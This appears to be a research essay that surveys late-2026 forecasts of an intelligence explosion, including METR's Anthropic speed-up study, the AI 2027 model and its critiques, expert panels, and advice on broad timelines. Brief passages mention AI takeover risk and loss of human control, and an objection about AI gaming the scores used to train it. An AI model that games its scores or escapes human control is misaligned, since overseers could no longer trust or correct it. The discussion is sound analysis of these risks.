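*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises an economic objection to the 1.7. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, but became less comfortable with it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but didn't publicly rule out faster growth in the chips used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks such growth is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

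By Redwood Research's formula, twice as many experiment chips would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast even if AI gave researchers no extra help. By the same formula, a pace of 1.9 would require a researcher uplift of about 4.7 if experiment chips stayed on trend. With twice as many chips, an uplift of 2.7 would be enough, and AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.5 instead of 1.7.

This gap in the public evidence may not exist in METR's evidence. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic redacted data on key research inputs, so METR may have seen figures for experiment chips and allowed for them in its 80%, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

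Tadepalli also doubts the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. Even a sevenfold uplift would imply, by the same formula, that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment chips to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

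That figure underestimates AI's total effect because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be higher. The figure also comes from a different company. But asking people what they would give up is probably a better way to measure uplift than asking them for a multiple, because it makes them consider all their work, not just the tasks where AI helped most. If the answer at Anthropic were anywhere near 1.3, AI could not have caused most of a doubling.

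The group's forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) require a further step that METR's study doesn't address. Many people with long timelines accept that AI might automate AI research soon, but expect it to struggle for years in fields where data are scarce and results are hard to judge. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings at Anthropic give them no reason to change that expectation. The evidence for a SAR in 2027 is therefore stronger than the evidence for a TED-AI that year.

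### A result the model had almost excluded

In mid-August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the forecasters' versions, gave a less than 4% probability that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November.

One possible explanation is that the model is sound and 2026 turned out to be one of its fast futures. Discarding the slower simulations is the right response if so. But a forecaster should also consider that the model might be wrong. Suppose you were 80% confident in the model in August, and thought that if it was wrong, a pace of 1.7 by November had a 30% chance. Once you accept the 1.7, your confidence in the model should fall to

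(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 35%.

The 80% and 30% are invented, but the conclusion holds fairly generally. A result that a model nearly ruled out is evidence against the model itself, as well as against its slower simulations. The February 2027 date comes entirely from the few simulations consistent with that result.

How the model was wrong also matters. AI may be closer to automating research than the forecasters believed. Or it may still be far from automating research but speed it up more than they believed, in which case a pace of 1.7 is weaker evidence about when AI will be able to work alone. The surviving simulations mostly assume that AI is closer to automating research, since in the typical one it already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could contribute little on its own to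 the most important parts of model training.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error by trying different inputs and changes to the model, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Until they know what went wrong, the simpler extrapolations seem more trustworthy than the full model's February date, even though the full model is the group's only method meant to represent the feedback loop in detail.

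The model's forecast was too slow, so its failure supports sceptics less than it might seem to. If the 1.7 figure is right, any forecast that predicted less help from AI than Kokotajlo's did was even less accurate.

### How the group's dates have moved

*Introducing AI 2027*, a post that accompanied the scenario on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode (the single most likely year), and because changing it "would be annoying". Other members had later medians, so the post suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures they expected.

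| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

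The superhuman coder was an earlier and slightly more demanding version of the Automated Coder.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with one that put full coding automation about three to five years later. A large part of the change came from expecting less research speed-up before coding was fully automated. In November 2026, that speed-up turned out to be much larger than the new model had predicted.

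In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, after METR revised its measure of the length of task AI can complete and new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5; both had previously said 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change was based on his judgement rather than a measurement, and at one doubling every four months, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

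The forecasts had shifted only slightly by August, and the three forecasters still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland made a very large revision in November. His August median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but by November he thought a SAR, the more demanding milestone, was likely by the end of 2027.

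Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something important, and the group publishes its changes and usually explains them. But Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved by about two years between January and August 2026, so a median given to the month could easily be wrong by a year or two.

The group also compared *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Other ways of averaging gave figures between 58% and 84%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July gave a figure of 75%.

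In the scenario, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. At 65% of that pace, full coding automation would come in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff numbers to slow, which would delay both milestones further unless help from AI compensated.

In August, the estimated speed-up AI gave to research was still far behind the scenario, and further behind than the other measures. If METR is right, the speed-up was ahead of the scenario by November, so either it rose very quickly in the autumn or the August estimate was too low. Nobody outside the companies can tell which.

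Naam thinks AI progress is much further behind *AI 2027*. He calculates that the task lengths in the original scenario are 111 times those OpenAI has measured on its own researchers' work, and 114 times those Google has measured. OpenAI's figure is about 16 minutes, which implies that the scenario called for about 30 hours. Even allowing for the objections to his figures, AI could be on schedule on benchmarks while being well behind schedule on actual work.

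### The curve that reached infinity

In mid-2025, a computational physicist published a long critique of *AI 2027*'s timelines model on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. The critic examined the code as well as the text, and concluded that the model's basic structure was questionable and barely tested against data.

Part of the model projected the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time. It started at 15 minutes, with a typical first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months, and about the same to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, infinitely many doublings take

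4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

On the model's curve, AI could complete infinitely long tasks in less than four years, whatever task length the curve started from. When one reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035.

Because of the same property, the task length required of a superhuman coder barely affects the forecast. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take a person ten years, while another forecaster thought a month and a half was enough. The table counts these as 20,000 and 250 working hours. It leaves out the model's separate adjustment for AI speeding up research.

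| Task length required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A month and a half | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |

With ordinary exponential growth, this disagreement is worth more than two years. With the faster curve, it is worth eight months.

The critic accepted that a curve can break down eventually and still be a good approximation for a few years, but complained that the forecasters had given little reason to choose this one. They had used the same 10% in every simulation, even though it was among the most influential numbers in the model. One of their arguments for the curve was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. The critic showed that, if anything, this meant the true trend was slower, because when companies held earlier models longer before release, more time passed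 between finished models than the release dates suggest.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He disagreed with parts of its method and philosophy, accepted some of its points, and agreed to remove the argument about release dates. He also produced a new version of the model in which the 10% could vary. The critic thought this fixed a minority of the problems. Lifland has since written that he was glad he had set his own median at 2030, later than the old model's December 2028, to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify.

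The specific complaint about the curve matters less now because Lifland and colleagues prefer to extrapolate coding uplift. In August 2026, they said that relying on task lengths had "huge weaknesses", including the strong disagreement over whether growth is faster than exponential. The critic also warned that the fast doubling in 2024 and 2025 might be temporary, but it has continued so far. The assumed doubling time of 4.5 months was close to the group's estimate a year later, and METR's latest figure is shorter still.

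The more general objections still apply. Many of the important inputs are still forecasters' guesses, and the current model failed its clearest test so far, the November result. The method based on uplift per index point also partly resembles the old curve, because it assumes that a growth rate that seems to have risen over about a year will keep rising. That assumption produces faster-than-exponential growth from very little data.

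### Small changes in growth, large changes in the date

The simplest model in the August update shows how sensitive these dates are. It defines coding uplift as the number of times faster programmers work because of AI, and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the excess was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, so the wait is

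4.25 × 5 months = 21 months,

and the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The doubling time is the least certain of these inputs. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Correcting for the jump at Claude Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months because other researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

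| Doubling time of the excess | Automated Coder arrives |
| --- | --- |
| 2 months (surveys taken at face value) | About May 2027 |
| 3.5 months (corrected for Mythos Preview) | November 2027 |
| 5 months (Kokotajlo's estimate) | May 2028 |
| 7 months (a slower guess, for comparison) | February 2029 |

The first three rows are interpretations of the same surveys, with an allowance for other people's opinions, and they differ by a year. Changing 3.5 months to 7 months moves the date by 15 months.

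The forecast date also depends on the starting uplift. If uplift in August was 4, as the employees reported, a doubling time of 5 months gives September 2027. If it was 1.3, the figure Tadepalli derived from OpenAI's survey, the same doubling time gives February 2029. Exaggeration in the surveys affects the doubling time much less than it affects the starting uplift, as long as people exaggerate by about the same amount every time.

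A feedback loop increases this sensitivity, because a slightly faster start also makes later growth faster. Mowshowitz notes of the November forecasts that small changes in acceleration can lead to dramatic differences in timing. A year-long take-off would have to start by the end of 2027 to meet the deadline. In this simple model, if the doubling time is 3.5 months, AI becomes able to do all the coding less than two months before the end of 2027, and it would have to match the best researchers' taste in the time left. If the doubling time is 5 months, AI can't do all the coding until after 2027.

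## What do researchers and forecasters believe?

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at around 20% (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Both meant an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. They agreed that their numbers aren't hugely different and that the world needs a plan in either case.

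Researchers and forecasters mainly disagree about whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement, on a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data, for long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence that it can. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. For the chance of both to exceed 50%, each step has to be well above 50%. For example, a 75% chance of automation in time and a 70% chance of a large acceleration give a 53% chance of both.

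Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, yet he still gives a 10% to 20% chance of an explosion in the next few years, far above the 1% that would count as ruling it out.

### The early forecasts

Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual take-off in 2018, now gives one of the earliest forecasts. In an interview published on 16 November as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI development doesn't slow down. By superintelligence, he meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it. In 2018, he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That prediction would probably fail if superintelligence arrived within a year and economic growth followed quickly.

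His estimate of the risk that AI takes over is lower, at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. The two figures fit together. If superintelligence has a one-third chance and people lose control of it half the time, the risk is about 17%, and Christiano does say that the risk is significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. The 10% also allows for the possibility that they slow down. (The half is only an illustration.)

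In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that a week earlier, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano had called a takeover within three years a high risk. Christiano said he had changed his mind because of METR's finding at Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

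Patel changed his mind even faster. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and finds 2027 plausible. His main reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI now excels at.

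The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a SAR is likely in 2027. Mowshowitz is more cautious and puts the probability below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development down and nothing close to a SAR exists by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked. He advises people to choose plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

### Later medians, wide ranges

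Earlier in 2026, Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years from then, so he gave it about a 10% chance of arriving by 2029.

Ord's interval is wide because well-informed people disagree. He doesn't see what would justify a narrow range of dates, since adopting one means assuming that many equally informed people are wrong. Many of those people also have wide ranges. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

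This is a good argument for a wide range, but it doesn't determine which years the range should cover. If Ord's date depends partly on what other informed people think, it should change when their views do, and in the autumn several of them moved their dates much earlier. Erdil has also moved his, though by less, from his previous median of 2045.

### The expert panel

The most systematic recent poll comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

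AGI here means a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert puts the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 under the same condition.

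News reports and summaries often quote the 2050 without its condition. Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall median is therefore in the late 2050s.

Reporting only the panel's AGI dates makes the experts sound more sceptical than they are. The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and 10 compares with the rise of humans. Experts on average gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. So they saw a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. These forecasts are compatible, since AI might transform the world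 while still failing at a few professions.

The published summary doesn't give a probability for the end of 2028, but the 20% by 2039 limits it. If that 20% were spread evenly over the years from the survey to 2039, the probability by the end of 2028 would be about 4%. If the yearly chance instead rose steadily from zero, the probability by then would be just under 1%. These figures are for AGI by a strict definition, and a fast take-off would be less likely still. In spring 2026, the median expert was probably close to ruling out a take-off by the end of 2028, and may already have ruled it out.

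### What the sceptics doubt

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims. The first is that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, and so speed up its own progress. The second is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that superintelligence will then change the world within a few years, whereas electricity took decades to do so. Each claim is about both direction and speed, so a sceptic can accept where AI is heading but doubt how fast it will get there. Williams thinks sceptics can't just call the believers charlatans, because the believers include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records.

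Most people who responded to the November forecasts doubt one of the three in particular. Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback loop in AI research is anywhere near strong enough to sustain itself. He still expects progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next."

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also doubts the feedback loop, but because of how organisations work. When Anthropic published its graph of automation levels in September, people began to speculate about an intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that people confuse several steps, none of which guarantees the next: delegating a task, automating a task, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

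Narayanan's best evidence is software engineering. A year earlier, many people thought that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point, and they still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI research to go the same way, because AI can take over any task that somebody can specify, but people will still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If every researcher uses similar AI models, their ideas may become more alike, which may slow science further.

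METR's findings two months later count against part of Narayanan's argument. At Anthropic, the measured pace of progress roughly doubled while people still directed the work, so progress could speed up before anyone automated the whole process. But METR measured well-specified tasks, and Narayanan would presumably reply that true progress is visible only in retrospect. The findings are also consistent with his claim about the human bottleneck, since a bottleneck can allow the pace to double and still prevent runaway progress.

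Narayanan's forecast is partly a recommendation. He thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and he wants regulators to focus on "full" self-improvement, the closed loop that would remove it. He does not treat that loop as impossible. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a slower outcome wouldn't refute it if companies or governments kept the bottleneck in place, as Narayanan hopes.

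Karthik Tadepalli objects to the step from AI research to everything else. Tadepalli finds it generally plausible that tasks with hard-to-judge results will hold AI back, but admits to not having thought about it nearly enough to argue the case. The objection is therefore a good reason to be less confident in superintelligence in 2027, but it does little to rule it out.

Patel answered objections of this kind in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A reader who uses AI at work every day had told him that it was nowhere near as capable as he implied. Patel largely agreed, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He thinks this won't last, because once AI is good at AI research, it will improve as much in a single year as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those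 models came out about six years apart, so progress would have to be about six times as fast, whereas METR found a twofold speedup.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into something a computer can score without the AI gaming the score. Patel replied that AI research already has good scores, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he helped fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the gain came from filtering data and generating synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers do without experts from other fields. This answers the objection fairly well for text from the internet, but less convincingly for the skills of a lawyer or a manager,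 where much of what matters was never written down.

In April 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that argues mainly against the last of Williams's three claims, rapid change in the world. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so "normal" allows for enormous effects. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that people who adopted the view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. They also find it hard to identify a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

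If society absorbs new technology slowly, as some researchers argue, the economic effects of AI will arrive late. But a take-off is a rapid increase in what AI can do, and it could finish inside a few data centres before most businesses had changed how they work. Slow adoption alone is therefore little evidence against a take-off by the end of 2028.

### What Hinton, Bengio and the companies' scientists agreed on

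On 28 September 2026, Alan Chan and a long list of co-authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The list includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. People have cited it as proof that leading scientists expect an explosion, but its summary claims less than that:

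- Automating AI research "could lead" to an intelligence explosion.
- "Preliminary evidence suggests" that the feedback loop could overcome obstacles such as diminishing returns.
- "Some experts think" that companies could fully automate AI research within the next few years.

The summary gives no probability or date of its own. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), a news report published the same day, states the possibility more firmly in one place, where Olson writes that self-improving models "will create" an explosion. The article later reports that Chan and the others consider an explosion far from certain. They say that a shortage of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs could each prevent many of the scenarios they describe.

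The paper makes the two weakest of the four claims that "a fast take-off could come" can express: that an intelligence explosion is possible, and that it is likely enough for heads of government to prepare urgently. Its recommendations fit that level of confidence. They include auditors inside the leading companies, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and emergency plans. Most of them would be worth having even if the chance of an explosion were only a few per cent.

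A paper with so many authors usually contains only claims they all accept, and some of them probably believe much more. This one is valuable as evidence because scientists at competing companies, and academics with no stake in any of them, endorsed its modest claim that nobody can rule out an intelligence explosion. They did so more than a month before METR published its study of Anthropic.

### Who has been right so far?

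The best-known test of AI forecasters began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. By 2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI progress that followed.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
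| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did worse. The same people were too optimistic about two other technologies, so pessimism about technology alone doesn't explain the error. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

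The ratio of the averages, about 2.5, is a fairer guide to how far these results should shift trust from superforecasters to experts than the product of the four ratios in the table. The product makes the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' view, but it treats the four outcomes as independent. They have much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

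Forecasters have made their largest errors in mathematics. A December 2024 survey covered more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved one in September 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

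The expert panel did better, but still expected progress to be slower than it was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is constant over the 15 years, and it happened within the first year. In spring 2026, the panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and the public predicted 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

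Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked quite well. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, 15 months away. If progress over longer periods also takes one to three times as long as promised, which nobody has tested, the system would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030.

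Forecasters who follow AI closely have sometimes been accurate. In a survey run by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted AI's progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. They expected a best score of 40% on the FrontierMath benchmark, and the actual best was 40.7%. They overestimated the best score on one coding benchmark by seven points and underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20. Their worst error was on revenue. They predicted a combined annualised $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion. Most of the forecasters had heard about the survey through the organisers' newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

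The data don't quite support placing more trust in people with short timelines. In the 2025 survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to views about long-term risk. Epoch AI's explanation is that many people with long timelines, such as Erdil, don't expect AI to do badly on benchmarks but think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AI is to replacing people.

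Experts and superforecasters have mostly expected AI to improve at checkable tasks more slowly than it has, so it makes sense to move their dates for automating research somewhat earlier. Their record is much less informative about work that is hard to grade. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### Why the numbers can't be averaged

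| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, with no large deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Explosion that produces AI beyond any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
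| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same explosion as Kokotajlo | 10–20% within about three years |
| Ord | Earlier in 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Median expert on the panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | 80% before 2100, and 2050 as the median if so |

The rows mostly describe different events. A SAR only has to be good at AI research, so it could exist for years before AGI as the panel defines it. The panel's question also adds a delay, because most of a large group has to agree that AGI has arrived, and people still disagree about whether it already has.

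Several forecasts also leave out the chance that somebody deliberately slows AI down, so a reader has to account for it before using them to predict what will happen. If there is a 30% probability of a slowdown long enough to push superintelligence past the next year, Christiano's one in three becomes 23%. A forecaster who says 23% after allowing for that slowdown may therefore agree with him completely.

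Another problem is that the panel answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, before Anthropic's graph of its own automation and before METR's study. It is hard to guess how much these would have changed its answers. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale, while Patel's date for superintelligence moved by years in three months.

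The November forecasts are recent, but Christiano and Patel both cite METR's study, so their forecasts aren't independent of the AI Futures Project's. Patel also worked on much of his essay with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

Who gets asked may also skew the results, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to work on it, write about it and fill in surveys about it. Many forecasters have money or reputation at stake, though these interests don't all favour the same forecast. Christiano's forecast, for example, is hard to see as marketing, because he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better. That would take months and would hold back the company whose foundation he helps to oversee.

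Averaging forecasters' median dates can hide the probability they give to short timelines. A forecaster with a median of 2028 and another with a median of 2050 have an average of 2039, a year that neither considers especially likely. If the first gives the milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 and the second gives it 2%, their average probability for that date is 31%, even though their average median is 2039.

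It makes sense to combine probabilities when people have answered the same question at about the same time. Kokotajlo and Erdil nearly did, although Patel's written summary refers to the period before 2029 and Erdil spoke of the next three years. Spreading Erdil's 10–20% evenly over three years gives about 7–14% by the end of 2028. Averaging 10% for Erdil with 55% for Kokotajlo gives about 33%. Including the panel's 2% would lower the average to 22%, but much of the drop would come from the fact that the panel considered a harder milestone and was surveyed in the spring.

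## How should confidence in short timelines be stated?

Well-informed people still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world. Toby Ord therefore argues in *Broad Timelines* that most of us should have a broad timeline, which spreads the probability over many years, rather than a short or long one.

Ord adds that the best-known people on each side have broad timelines. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks mixing the three would be a reasonable choice.

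### One forecast, four summaries

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood in early 2026, of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The summaries in the table are all accurate, but they leave very different impressions.

| Summary | What a listener might conclude | What the listener would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The most likely year is 2028." | It will happen in 2028. | The chance of it happening by then was only 27%. |
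| "My median is 2030." | It is three to five years away. | There was a 10% chance of it within about a year, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. |
| "My 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050." | Nobody has any idea. | The chance of it happening by January 2033 was 63%. |
| "28% by January 2029, and another 35% by January 2033." | It could easily come under this US president or the next. | There was a 24% chance that it would come after January 2037, if at all. |

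Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "four years" as "between three and five". He also jokes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He imagines a policymaker who, after understanding the whole distribution, replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord considers that a pretty good summary, though it undersells what the forecast contains. The fourth summary seems better for a government because it gives a probability for each period that somebody has to plan for.

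People who give single numbers can also seem to disagree when they don't. One person might warn that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another might reply that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's distribution, so the two may hold the same view.

### When a wide range is too wide

A broad timeline that never changes in response to new evidence has the same weakness as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every morning in a city where it rains on 30% of days. That forecast is right on average, but it is useless on a morning when everyone can see a storm coming. Disagreement among forecasters is also a weaker reason for a wide range when some of them gave their forecasts before the latest evidence, as the expert panel did in the spring.

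Benjamin Todd, for example, updated his forecasts too slowly. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the old one. The fast trend continued. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For two of the five panel forecasts he later checked, the result fell outside his stated range, and both forecasts were much too slow. A forecaster unsure which of two trends will hold does better to give each a probability and adjust those probabilities as results come in, because the midpoint may match neither trend.

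How far METR's November findings should move a broad timeline depends on how much more likely they were if advanced AI is coming before 2029 than if it is coming later. Ord's interval gave transformative AI about a 10% chance by early 2029, and Kokotajlo gave his own milestone 28%. The three likelihood ratios below are invented.

| Chance by early 2029, as stated in early 2026 | Findings twice as likely if AI comes early | Four times | Ten times |
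| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (Ord) | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 28% (Kokotajlo) | 44% | 61% | 80% |

Even a ratio of four leaves Ord's distribution very wide. The 10% he put on dates more than a century away would fall only to about 8%. A forecaster can therefore respond to the new evidence by tripling the probability they give to an early arrival and still have an 80% interval that covers most of a century.

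Forecasters have good reasons not to use the highest ratio. METR itself found several plausible interpretations of much of what it observed. Davidson also considers the findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. A forecaster who moves both forecasts by the same amount is probably moving one of them by the wrong amount.

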